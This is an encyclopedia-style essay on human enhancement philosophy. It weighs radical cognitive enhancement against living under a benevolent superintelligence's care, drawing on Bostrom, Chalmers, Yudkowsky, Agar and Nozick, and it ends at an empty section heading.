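# Becoming superintelligent oneself or being served by a superintelligence

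## The choice and the concepts it depends on

Philosophers of human enhancement, who study the use of technology to raise human capacities, ask whether people would do better to become superintelligent themselves or to live in the care of a superintelligent machine. The question presupposes an artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more able than any person and reliably does what is good for people. Some philosophers hold that people should keep enhancing themselves until their minds are about as capable as the AI's. Others think a human life is good enough, or better, and would leave the hard thinking to the machine. Another proposal is to join human brains to AI systems so closely that nobody could say which was serving the other.

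In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted that people would one day rebuild their own bodies, and that humanity might then split into one part that stayed human and another "groping unsteadily beyond it" (Blackford 2021, *Destiny and Desire*). *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), starts from a later argument about machines. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

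### The offer

Ines is a fifty-year-old schoolteacher in a world where a trustworthy superintelligence already runs the farms, hospitals and laboratories. It makes her two offers. Under the first, she stays roughly as she is, and the AI keeps her healthy for as long as she likes, houses and feeds her, answers any question she can think to ask, and finds her company and things to do. Under the second, it gradually enlarges her mind over decades or centuries, until it is comparable to the AI's. She doesn't have to hurry, and nobody will think worse of her for refusing.

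Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, an interstellar society, give a well-known picture of the first offer. The Culture's citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years, and artificial superintelligences called Minds run the main ships and settlements. A citizen who wants something asks a Mind how to get it. In *Amputation of Destiny*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) thought it obvious that these people ought to grow into Minds over time, and complained that they do not seem to get smarter as they age.

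The philosopher Bostrom (2008) sketches the second offer in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. A person's bad knee heals, they begin to understand difficult material, and they hear layers in music that they had missed. They play in a jazz band and write a first novel instead of spending their evenings watching television, and they spend weekends with new friends who have other interests instead of in the pub with old friends. These changes are all within the ordinary human range. By their 170th birthday, the person has gone beyond that range. They have invented new art forms, and they talk with contemporaries in a language descended from English that can express thoughts no unenhanced human could have. Bostrom goes little further because such a life becomes hard to imagine concretely. His 170-year-old is probably still far short of a superintelligence, so the sketch covers only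 the early part of Ines's path.

The case assumes that the AI works as its makers intended and that both offers are technically possible. Working as intended has to mean more than diligence. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. They are good at the tasks that support the colonies, but they never develop themselves further and have no theory of infectious disease. When colonies collapse, they keep tending the remaining ants and are not especially troubled. Unlike these humans, Ines's AI has to look after her good, which includes watching for dangers she would never have known to mention.

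Once a reader grants all this, much of the usual debate about enhancement falls away. Bostrom sorted objections to becoming posthuman into five levels: that it cannot be done, that it is too difficult or costly, that it would be bad for society, that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, and that human beings could not benefit from the change even if posthuman lives were good. The assumptions dispose of the first two, and of the third as well if the AI can keep the peace between enhanced and unenhanced people. The other two survive, because they concern what is good and for whom, and a safe AI does not settle either. Yudkowsky reached a similar point by stipulation. He held technology, lifespan and wealth fixed, supposed that both futures were open, and asked which one people would like. (His comparison was between letting existing people grow up first and creating new Minds at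 once, which is close to Ines's choice without being the same.)

The assumptions also leave open whether Ines can tell that the AI in the story is trustworthy, even though it is.

### Terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Schneider (2008) quotes Bostrom's definition, which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that only proved theorems would not qualify. Chalmers defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He admits that this assumes intelligence can be measured on a single scale, an assumption he makes for simplicity. If the comparison is even roughly right, Ines would have to become that much more intelligent than she is now.

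Service means that a well-meaning superintelligence provides for people who stay at roughly human level. Radical enhancement raises a person's capacities far above what humans can now attain. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Blackford quotes, contrasts it with moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to present human limits. He illustrates those limits with Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the long life of Jeanne Calment (1875–1997).

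A posthuman, in Bostrom's sense, is a being with at least one central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human can reach without new technology. He lists healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition (memory, reasoning and attention, as well as faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour) and emotion (the capacity to enjoy life and respond appropriately to events and people). A Culture citizen with ordinary intelligence and four centuries of health is therefore posthuman, and so is Ines if she takes the first offer and lives long enough. Both offers include health and long life, but they differ in cognition and whatever changes along with it.

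Merger means joining a human brain and an AI, for instance through an electronic implant, so closely that they work as one mind.

An upload is a mind copied or transferred from a person's brain and run on a computer. Uploading matters here because, as Chalmers argues, people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological minds will probably have to give up the biological brain in the long run. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three methods. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to single neurons, learn to reproduce their behaviour and replace them, until a computer does all the processing. Nondestructive uploading would record the brain in enough detail to copy it while leaving it intact, so the original and the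 copy would both exist afterwards. Whichever method Ines used, she would want to know whether the upload is conscious and whether it is her.

A convincing imitation of Ines would not be an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If someone asks the model about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of emulation, as Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring map of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and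 trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked very realistically, though no animal has a worm's nervous system and a fly's body.

Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method yet records the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and the largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre. The largest complete map, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026, is of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Even flies have not been uploaded, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, because such a map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strengths and delays. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*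 (2026) puts full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away, though in Ines's world a superintelligence would do the work.

### What makes a life go well

Saying that one of the offers is better for Ines is a claim about her well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines this as what is non-instrumentally good for a person, meaning good for her apart from what it leads to. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into the three families that Derek Parfit defined in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), quoted in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*. Hedonists think the best life is the happiest one, with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires over its whole length. Objective list theorists think some things, such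 as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

Ines's answer will depend a good deal on which of these theories she accepts. If she is a hedonist and the AI can make a human brain very happy, she has little reason to enlarge her mind, unless a larger one can hold more pleasure. If she is a desire theorist, she has to decide which self's desires count, because at fifty she may not want anything that growth provides, though a century of growth could leave her wanting nothing else. An objective list may give her reasons for either choice. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites, has positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Accomplishment favors growth, because it is the item that an AI that does everything can do least for. Relationships favor staying as she is,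 because she could outgrow her friends. Some philosophers also doubt that one theory fits every kind of being. If they are right, the enlarged Ines might need a different theory from the one that fits her now.

The same entry describes a test case for simple hedonism that closely resembles Ines's choice. A soul in a queue in heaven can choose either eighty years of fulfilling human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which is faintly pleasant and lasts as long as the soul likes. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure by duration and intensity, so on his view a long enough oyster life is better. Many people still choose the human life, seemingly because they value something that the oyster lacks the capacity for, however long it lives. It is less clear that they should then prefer a superintelligent life to a human one, since humans may already be past some threshold that the oyster never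 reaches.

### Four outcomes and one path

Chalmers listed four options for people in a world with minds greater than theirs: "extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration". In isolation, people live on with little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one group has moved into a virtual world. He expects many to find this unattractive, as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism. In inferiority, people and AI systems share a world and interact, but people are the lesser party. In integration, people become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading first and enhancing the upload.

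Being served by a superintelligence is the most benign form of inferiority to it. Chalmers allows that inferiority may be more attractive if the AI systems value human happiness above all else, but he still thinks it "much preferable" for people to be their peers. He has two objections to inferiority in general. First, artificial systems would run so much faster than people that the arrangement may be unworkable. This has little force against Ines's AI, which can think at any speed and still talk at her pace. Second, inferiority threatens "to greatly diminish the significance of our lives", and it is not obvious that a benevolent AI would prevent this. Chalmers doesn't argue for the second objection, so others have to defend it.

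Schneider describes how integration might go for one person. The dates are only illustrative, and the story roughly follows the path generally hoped for by transhumanists, who favour using technology to take humanity past its present limits. In 2025 a technophile buys a mobile internet connection for her retina and extra neural circuitry for her working memory. By 2040 nanotechnological therapies are lengthening her life. By 2060 several small changes have together made her posthuman. Unenhanced people now seem intellectually disabled to her, though she supports their right to stay as they are. By 2600 she has gradually added so much better circuitry that her intellect no longer differs in kind from a superintelligent AI's, and only her origin sets her apart.

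The first of those dates has passed without retinal internet going on sale, but this matters little because the timeline is only an illustration. Its proportions are more interesting, since becoming posthuman takes thirty-five years and becoming superintelligent takes another 540. Superintelligent AI also helps to develop the enhancements along the way, so Ines would depend on the AI under either offer, at least until she had caught up with it. Schneider questions whether the technophile of 2025 would still exist in 2600 to enjoy the result.

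### Where the positions part

Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all lean towards growth, for different reasons. Chalmers wants people to be the equals of the minds around them. Bostrom makes the modest claim that for most people now alive there is some posthuman way of living that it could be good for them to take up. He does not compare it with life under a superintelligence's care. Yudkowsky wants existing people to remain the main characters of their own story and to grow at a pace that is good for them. Agar, by contrast, endorses only moderate enhancement and argues that people who fully understood the radical kind would prefer to stay much as they are. His argument is about enhancement, but with a superintelligent servant people would give up much less by staying as they are, since Ines could have the cures and discoveries without becoming the sort of mind that finds them. Advocates of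 merger hope to gain the capacities of a superintelligence while keeping the human brain, and without living beneath a separate and greater mind.

People disagree partly about whether greater capacities make a life better, and whether the presence of greater minds makes a human life worse. Even if Ines answers yes to both, she may refuse to become superintelligent, because the resulting mind might not be her, or might be her but no longer love anything she loves now. She also can't know beforehand what she would be choosing, and Blackford adds that radical enhancement would change the standards by which she later judged the choice. If she is instead served by an AI that does everything better than she can, it is hard to say what her efforts are for. She would also have to consent to its work and somehow check it, though its thinking may be as far beyond hers as hers is beyond a mouse's.

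## The argument that greater capacities make better lives

### Two theses

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* makes the fullest case for something like Ines's second offer. In it, Bostrom argues that some posthuman ways of being would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. Both claims are weaker than they sound, since he accepts that many posthuman lives would be wretched, as many human lives are, and that a few people might have no posthuman life worth changing into.

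Bostrom needs the second thesis because changing into someone with a better life isn't always good for the person who changes. Suppose Joe Bloggs agrees that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. Bloggs still might not gain by turning into Haydn, since he would have to lose his memories, goals and personality, and so would no longer exist to enjoy that life. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman is different, because a person could keep their memories, goals and personality and add to them.

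Bostrom answers only the last two of his five levels of objection, which concern how good posthuman lives would be and whether human beings could benefit from becoming posthuman.

When Bostrom calls a capacity valuable, he means that it normally makes a life go better, as money does, even though someone might be robbed and murdered for having it. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, thinks the link between capacity and benefit is too loose to support the argument. He borrows the example of Cynthia, a very empathetic woman who could have been a kind social worker but sells nonexistent properties to pensioners. Her case would be a serious problem for the claim that enhancement reliably makes people better off, but Bostrom claims only that good posthuman lives exist and that most people could have one. The example does show that Ines should ask what she would do with a larger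 mind before she accepts it.

### What people already want

Bostrom's main argument starts from the value people already place on healthspan, cognition and emotional capacity. Those who have the most of these often want more, and he sees no reason why the benefit of having more should stop at the present human limit.

Bostrom's best evidence concerns healthspan. In one American poll, only 27 percent of people said they would like to live to 100 or older, yet 64 percent said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up smoking, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people treat the first question as a game and give the answer that sounds wise. He puts more weight on the choices of old people, because he thinks a ninety-year-old can judge better than a twenty-year-old whether life at ninety is worth having. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged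 80 to 98, 40.8 percent would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 27.8 percent would give up at most one month in twelve.

He reasons the same way about cognition. Musically gifted people tend to work harder at music than people with no ear for it. Fame and money explain some of this, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for the rest of their lives, with books, instruments and paints. He expects the most gifted would still work at least as hard as the others to improve. A hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but he sees no similar decline in what gifted people get from a little more ability.

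The prison case is a guess, and Bostrom says he is relying on anecdotes and his own observations. He also admits in a footnote that the cause could run the other way. The best musicians may be the people who most wanted to be good at music and practised until they were. In that case, their appetite for more is weak evidence of what the ability is worth. Even if he is right about musicians, the trend covers only the human range. It gives some support for going just beyond the best living musician, but much less for a change as large as the one from a mouse to a person.

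Emotion is harder to argue about, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Bostrom points out that many people already work at becoming calmer, kinder or less afraid. He also suggests that some valuable emotions may need brain machinery that no human has. Young children can't see why adults care so much about romantic love, and adults may likewise fail to see the value of feelings they have never had.

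Vaccari calls this an appeal to popularity and doubts that these values are as popular as Bostrom assumes. He cites the observation that transhumanist ideas have met mostly indifference or dislike in Japan and other Asian countries. Bostrom himself warns that his argument isn't deductive, because people can desire something that is not desirable, and so can those best placed to judge it. He considers a theory on which something is valuable for a person if she would value it when perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it. No living person meets that standard, so even on this theory people's judgments are only evidence. A critic could overturn that evidence by showing, for example, that very old people make some mistake when they ask for another year of life.

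The strongest evidence, from the poll and the hospital study, concerns long and healthy life. Ines gets that under either offer, so the evidence does little to help her choose. On cognition, Bostrom has only the musicians and the imaginary prison.

### The valley and the ridge

Another of Bostrom's arguments relies on how little people know about the lives that could be possible. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a valley and hardly thinks about what lies outside it. A sage returns from the mountainside and reports seeing plains, forests, rivers and the sea. He suggests that so large a country probably contains resources of enormous value, though nobody has explored it. Bostrom says that far more lives are likewise open to someone with posthuman capacities than to someone with human ones, and that it would take a lack of imagination to suppose that all the best lives are among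 the small part people already know. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2005) makes the point by comparing people to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendships, and people may be equally unable to understand what posthumans would care about.

Part of this argument is simple mathematics. If Ines had greater capacities and could still live every life open to her now, her best possible life would be at least as good as it is now. But the additional lives might all be no better than the best one she could already live. It is also doubtful that every life open to her now would remain open. Some people build a life around slowly mastering the violin, and someone who could master it in an afternoon might no longer be able to live that life.

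Vaccari objects that something unknown can't be a reason for doing anything, and quotes Agar's remark that Bostrom is like a home buyer "prepared to purchase sight unseen". Bostrom answers with the philosopher David Lewis's theory, which ties value to what a person would want if she were fully acquainted with it. On this theory, a posthuman good could already be among Ines's values although she can't picture it, much as Bach's Mass in B Minor could be among the musical values of someone who has never heard it. Agar replies that the theory counts too many things as values. Posthumans with a keener sense of smell might delight in dog excrement, but that gives nobody a reason to want that sense of smell now.

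In a letter printed in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (Hughes and Bostrom, 2007), Bostrom concedes that people need not value something just because a posthuman would, since posthumans could be mistaken or corrupt. He maintains that people who examine their own values will find some that a human body cannot fully satisfy. This claim is safer, but his examples are freedom from disease, dementia and death, which again do little to distinguish becoming superintelligent from being served by a superintelligence.

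Not knowing what lies over the ridge is a decent reason to go and look, and *Transhumanist Values* recommends exploring carefully and in small steps. The tribe's scouts can also come home if they dislike the plains. Ines might be able to get her old mind back, but she would be using her enlarged mind to decide whether to ask for it.

### Growing up

Bostrom answers worries about identity by comparing becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has vastly greater cognitive capacities than the baby they once were, has different emotions, and has lost a few abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent. Remaining the same person might require being numerically one individual, continuing one life story, or keeping the same character or core traits. Any standard loose enough to count the baby and the adult as the same person also allows someone to remain the same person while becoming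 posthuman, if the change is no greater than that. Under a standard strict enough that becoming posthuman breaks identity, growing up breaks it too, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. Bostrom concludes that breaking identity in this strict sense is not a misfortune, and so is no reason to refuse posthuman capacities. He adds that if people normally matured into posthumans, they would pity anyone who failed to, as they now pity a child who never develops adult abilities.

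He uses the same reasoning against the philosopher Walter Glannon, who argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and intentions could not connect its distant parts. Adults don't remember being very small, and very small children have no plans for the coming decades. If Glannon were right, Bostrom says, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up. (He separately lists seven conditions, including gradual change and the keeping of old memories, under which identity is most likely to survive.)

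Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) presents the comparison as a fictional letter in which a possible future self asks a present-day human to make it real. To do so, the human must secure life against ageing and disease, expand cognition beyond any human genius, and elevate well-being. The writer promises that the change can be as gradual as a baby growing into an adult. In an earlier version, excerpted in the In the Medieval Middle blog post *Letter from Utopia* (2007), the writer describes the challenge as "To grow up." The letter is meant to stir a desire and adds little evidence. The writer asks readers to remember their best moment, then describes ordinary life as soot that settles on it an hour later. According to a summary published by IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller warns that such optimism about the future can bring extreme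 pessimism about the present.

The growing-up argument has a gap, because a standard of identity could allow a baby to become an adult and still not allow Ines to become something as far above her as she is above a mouse. Bostrom's wording covers only changes "no more profound" than growing up. Turning into his 170-year-old may be such a change, but turning into a superintelligence would probably take several of them in a row, and together they can amount to a more profound change than any one of them.

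The argument also can't show by itself that posthuman life is good. Growing up is good for children because adult life is good, which people know because billions have lived it. Failing to become posthuman would be a misfortune comparable to never growing up only if posthuman life were better than the life Ines would otherwise have, and Bostrom needs his other arguments to establish that.

Agar thinks the comparison fails for another reason. The philosopher John Danaher sets out Agar's argument in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Agar defines adulthood as the stage at which a being can make final decisions about the direction of its life, and childhood as the stage that prepares for this. Parents stop children from making commitments that their adult selves would regret. People who expect to become posthuman would be children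 again in this sense, because their present plans would have to depend on what a later self will want. But they would have no posthuman parents to tell them what that is. And if each enhanced self wanted further enhancement, they might never stop being children.

Danaher finds this weak. He says that Agar comes close to defining adulthood as the stage after which nobody should want to change, and that guides will exist as soon as the first people have made the transition. Ines has an even better answer, since the AI can advise her from the start. But a parent guiding a child has grown up herself, while the AI has always had a large mind and was never a schoolteacher. It could predict, probably very well, what Ines would come to care about, but until other people have made the transition, she can't ask anyone who has been through it.

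Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, adds that most children want to grow up. They love their toys but are also excited about doing what their parents do. An adult who doesn't want or expect to become posthuman can reject the judgement of an imagined posthuman self who thinks her marriage worthless. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls Ines childish for staying as she is. It doesn't show whether she would be better off changing, because a child who sincerely refused to grow up could still be making a mistake.

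### The clover and the rhododendron

A different objection is that what is good for a creature depends on its way of life. Growing into a rhododendron would not be good for a clover, even though the rhododendron is bigger and has showier flowers. A thriving clover is doing just as well as a thriving rhododendron. By the same reasoning, a flourishing human life may lack nothing, and posthuman goods would be good only for posthumans.

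Bostrom replies that the objection is partly about identity, because the clover would presumably not survive the change. To the rest of the objection, he replies that people are not plants. A clover "needs" water only in the sense that a clock needs winding, whereas a person has interests in the literal sense, which depend at least partly on what she cares about or would care about under certain conditions. People also have no single fixed function. A farmer has reason to tend her crops while she farms, but that gives her no reason to remain a farmer. Likewise, a human being's reason to sleep is not a reason to refuse to become someone who doesn't need sleep.

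The reply works well for needs such as sleep, which few people would miss, but less well for attachments. If Ines loves her husband, she may want to go on loving him, and it won't console her to hear that her reasons would disappear along with the love. Bostrom accepts that such interests exist. In his example, Mr Bloggs is so devoted to Mrs Bloggs, who does not want him to become posthuman, that the change might be bad for him overall. Bostrom treats him as a special case and says most people could keep their commitments, some of them better than before. Agar thinks many of the things people care about most depend on human-level capacities, so he would see Mr Bloggs as fairly typical.

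Some philosophers hold that human nature has a built-in purpose, or *telos*. If so, becoming posthuman might defeat it. Bostrom considers two candidates. The first, drawn from evolution, is to spread one's genes, which a man today might do best by donating as much sperm as possible. Bostrom knows of no moral philosopher who thinks that spreading one's genes is what makes a life good. The second goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that human beings are rational animals whose purpose is to develop and exercise reason. A posthuman could do this as well as a human, and Bostrom points out that anyone who accepts the Aristotelian view therefore has a reason to favour greater cognitive capacities.

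He doesn't say that he accepts it himself. Those who do may also disagree about how much reason is enough. If the purpose is to exercise whatever reason one has, Ines can fulfil it by using her present brain well. But if it is to develop reason as far as it will go, she could never say that she had finished once a technology removed the limit.

### What a servant can do for her

The person in Bostrom's sketch starts with roughly the life humans have now, including a bad knee and four hours of television a day. Ines would give up a much better life by becoming superintelligent, because the AI will treat her knee whichever offer she takes. We therefore need to separate Bostrom's arguments for having a larger mind from those that only support having the use of one.

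Much of the value of intelligence lies in what it gets done, such as curing diseases, designing bridges and settling questions of fact. Ines benefits from these whoever does the thinking, so she can leave them to the AI. But if the AI understands a proof, enjoys a string quartet or writes a poem in her place, she hasn't done so herself. The future self in *Letter from Utopia* values intelligence in both ways. It writes that "Mind is a means", because without insight the traveller gets lost, and that "Mind is also an end", because Utopia will exist in awareness. A superintelligent guide can keep Ines from getting lost, which leaves the second reason for her to become more intelligent herself.

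A superintelligent servant could provide almost all the gains in healthspan, but only some of the gains in cognition, even among Bostrom's own examples. He asks who would not want to remember names and faces better, and the AI could whisper the names in Ines's ear. But he also mentions grasping difficult ideas and appreciating music more deeply, which nobody can do for her. The AI could lift her mood without making her any cleverer, but her brain would have to change for her to feel an emotion that human brains can't produce.

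When the alternative is being served by a superintelligence, the imaginary prison is the most important part of Bostrom's argument from existing values. He designed it to remove every outside reward for ability, and a perfect servant removes most of the same rewards. If he is right about the prisoners, some people would still want greater mental abilities even if a servant did everything useful for them. The valley story is less persuasive here because the sage promises natural resources, which a porter could carry down to villagers who never leave home. But Bostrom uses the resources to represent ways of living, which the villagers could have only by going themselves.

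Understanding is the clearest case. When the AI tells Ines that a theorem is true, she can know that it is true without seeing why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, understanding typically seems harder to acquire than knowledge and more of an accomplishment. *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding* argues that a speaker can't plausibly give a hearer the understanding of a whole subject in the way one can pass on a piece of knowledge. A good teacher can arrange things so that the student comes to understand the subject herself, and the AI would be the best teacher anyone has ever had.

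Teaching can't take a student past the limits of her brain. Bostrom's examples of what lies beyond those limits, in *Transhumanist Values*, are picturing a 200-dimensional hypersphere and reading every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall and understanding. Growth would have an advantage over service only beyond such limits, and Ines is nowhere near most of them. With centuries of health and a perfect tutor, she could learn physics, Mandarin and counterpoint and still have most of human knowledge left to learn. So she has reason to grow early only if what lies beyond human understanding is worth more than all this, or if a larger mind would let her enjoy even the human part much more. Bostrom gives her some reason to believe both, but no way to tell how large either gain would be.

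The AI also can't appreciate things on Ines's behalf. It can compose the best music that human ears can follow, but it can't hear for her the music that Bostrom's 170-year-old listens to, which is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Creation is a weaker reason for growth, because people can make something of their own without an enlarged mind. A larger mind would let Ines make things she can't make now, but the AI could presumably make them too. Both offers also raise the problem of what value effort has in such a world.

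Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined devices very close to both offers. His best-known machine gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. He thought most would refuse it because they want to do things and to be a certain sort of person. He then imagined a "transformation machine", which turns people into any sort of person they would like to be while they remain themselves, and a "result machine", which produces in the world any result they would have produced. Ines's second offer is a slow transformation machine, and a superintelligent servant is close to a result machine. All these machines disturbed Nozick because of "their living of our lives for us". That complaint counts against service if Ines lets the AI do everything. It also counts somewhat against growth, since the AI would enlarge her mind, but she would then use the enlarged mind herself.

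None of this makes the first offer degrading. The bioethicist Leon Kass feared that mastery over human nature would turn people into contented cows, like the drugged citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers that those citizens are less than human because their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds. By the same reasoning, Ines would not be degraded by staying as she is, because nobody has stunted her mind and her AI would teach her anything she could learn.

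Bostrom also assumes that his posthumans live among other posthumans, in a society that suits them about as well as present society suits humans and offers comparable opportunities. He assumes this partly to answer the objection that a lone posthuman would have no equals. When critics say that old challenges would become too easy, he replies that posthumans could take on harder ones. In Ines's world, a superintelligence may already have solved the harder ones. She may also have little company. Bostrom's 170-year-old has friends who speak the new language and play the new games, but if Ines's friends all take the first offer, she could have only the AI to talk to.

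## The argument that people should not be overshadowed by greater minds

Bostrom's arguments give Ines a reason to grow only if a larger mind would make her life better. Yudkowsky has an argument that would apply even if both offers gave her an equally good life, because it concerns who decides how that life goes. He made it in Fun Theory, his 2008 and 2009 series of essays about what a future would need for people to want to live in it.

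### The lion and the Minds

In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help the talking lion Aslan overthrow a witch in Narnia. But Aslan gathers the army before they arrive, could have led it without them, and defeats the witch himself. Yudkowsky complains in *Amputation of Destiny* that "the kids are just along for the ride". Nobody treats them badly, but the story would have gone much the same if they had stayed at home.

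Yudkowsky thinks the citizens of Banks's Culture are in the same position, with the Minds in place of the lion. They play complicated games, but the results have no lasting consequences. The Minds never tell them to work something out for themselves, so they have little reason to become stronger. Banks writes that the Culture could meet every desire from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless". It tries to satisfy that urge through Contact, an organisation that intervenes in less advanced civilisations for their own good. Yudkowsky doubts that this can justify anyone's life. Rescuers eventually run out of people to rescue, and until then the Minds could do the work better and faster, so the human jobs in Contact exist mainly to make people feel needed.

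Yudkowsky would object to the Culture's Minds even if laws stopped them from manipulating people, the habit that an admirer of the Culture might consider the real problem. He objects to having greater minds close by, taking part in the same affairs as people. Their existence elsewhere doesn't bother him, since he thinks the universe is big enough to contain vast numbers of them already. Other things being equal, he expects most people to prefer a world without such neighbours, and he treats that preference as strong though not conclusive evidence about which future to build.

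This argument combines a complaint about feelings with one about control. Yudkowsky states the first in *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series: "Most people don't like being overshadowed." The complaint about control would remain even if a drug made everyone perfectly happy to be overshadowed by a Mind.

### Help that leaves nothing to steer

Yudkowsky develops the complaint about control in *Free to Optimize*. He imagines an AI that wants a certain person to have at least a million dollars. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by her own efforts, so it gives her $250 and leaves. Although she earned nearly all of the money herself, her work made no difference to the total, because if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole million. Giving her a flat million regardless of her earnings would have helped her far more and controlled her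 less, because every dollar she earned would have added to it.

A reader objected that the person's choice still matters, since it determines whether she earns her riches or lives idly on a gift. This is true, because the AI takes away her control only over what it guarantees. Some guarantees are welcome. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't care whether he or the AI cured cancer, so long as somebody did, and Ines presumably feels the same about her own health. She might feel differently about an AI that made sure she was never lonely, because she could then no longer take credit for her friendships or blame for losing them.

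He also worries that people will stop trying if help is too reliable, just as some children of very rich parents never become strong. An AI could avoid this by lying about how much it would help, but he rejects lying because people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe they do. Ines could decline the help, but according to *31 Laws of Fun*, having a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real even to someone who never takes it. If she spends ten years on a problem, she'll know the whole time that the AI could solve it in under an hour.

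Others share Yudkowsky's concern about control. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, cautions against systems that treat well-being as one quantity to maximise rather than a domain "in which persons author their own lives".

### A guardian that sets the rules

Yudkowsky still wants a superintelligence, but one that behaves more like gravity than like a god. People pray to a god because it might make an exception for them, but gravity makes none, so they learn how it works and build aeroplanes. He therefore suggests that the AI give people a world with better rules, which are the same for everyone and simple enough to understand, and otherwise leave them alone.

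He had already sketched such rules in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at. They would work like laws of nature rather than legislation, and an ordinary person could learn them all in a reasonable time. He would repeal the present rule that people age, weaken and die. He offered the rules as a guess and did not want programmers to build them in.

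In this setting, existing people would grow at a pace that suits them. How fast that should be is a separate, large question. They would then decide what kind of galaxy to make and whether to fill it with new Minds. Newly created people might have different emotions, so living beneath greater minds would not trouble them. Yudkowsky wanted at least some of the key decisions to stay with people now alive, who would grow into the minds that later reconsider those decisions.

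This would give Ines parts of both offers. The AI would keep her healthy, as the first offer promises, but it wouldn't answer all her questions or find her company. She would grow, as in the second offer, but by her own efforts and alongside everyone else.

One reader of *Free to Optimize* compared the plan to unemployment benefit. He would much rather have a fixed weekly sum, on known conditions, than a well-meaning official who decides what he deserves and whether the money would make him lazy. Another reader feared that rules good enough to prevent disasters would be too complicated to understand, so people would in effect live under an alien mind. Yudkowsky answered that people need to understand the rules but not the process that produced them. A third reader wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that the AI had thought up.

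That last complaint is the hardest to answer, because whoever writes the rules has already made the biggest decision. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the rules should come from people themselves. The AI would work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act only where those wishes agreed. It would be readier to stop people from doing something they would regret than to push them towards a good they couldn't understand. But the wiser people whose wishes it followed would exist only in its calculations, and Ines would be relying on those calculations while poorly placed to check them.

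### A guardian that is nobody

Yudkowsky also wants the first superintelligence to be non-sentient, meaning that it has no subjective experience. His main reason, in *Can't Unbirth a Child*, is that nobody can rightly undo the creation of a person, whereas people can make a non-sentient AI sentient later, once they understand what they are doing. He imagines a sentient AI that makes trillions of sentient kin, who are peaceful, support themselves, care for one another, and love making giant cheesecakes most of all. Then they ask for the vote. Refusing would be apartheid, but agreeing would let them devote most of the galaxy to cheesecake. A single superintelligence could pose the same problem if it were so large that its interests outweighed humanity's.

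A non-sentient guardian would also partly address the first complaint. Aslan overshadows the children because he is a character in the story, whereas the weather can decide a battle without becoming its hero. The second complaint would remain, because a machine without feelings that runs every detail of Ines's life would leave her as little to decide as a Mind would. Yudkowsky therefore needs the guardian to follow the hands-off rules as well as to be non-sentient.

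### Fast growers and willing passengers

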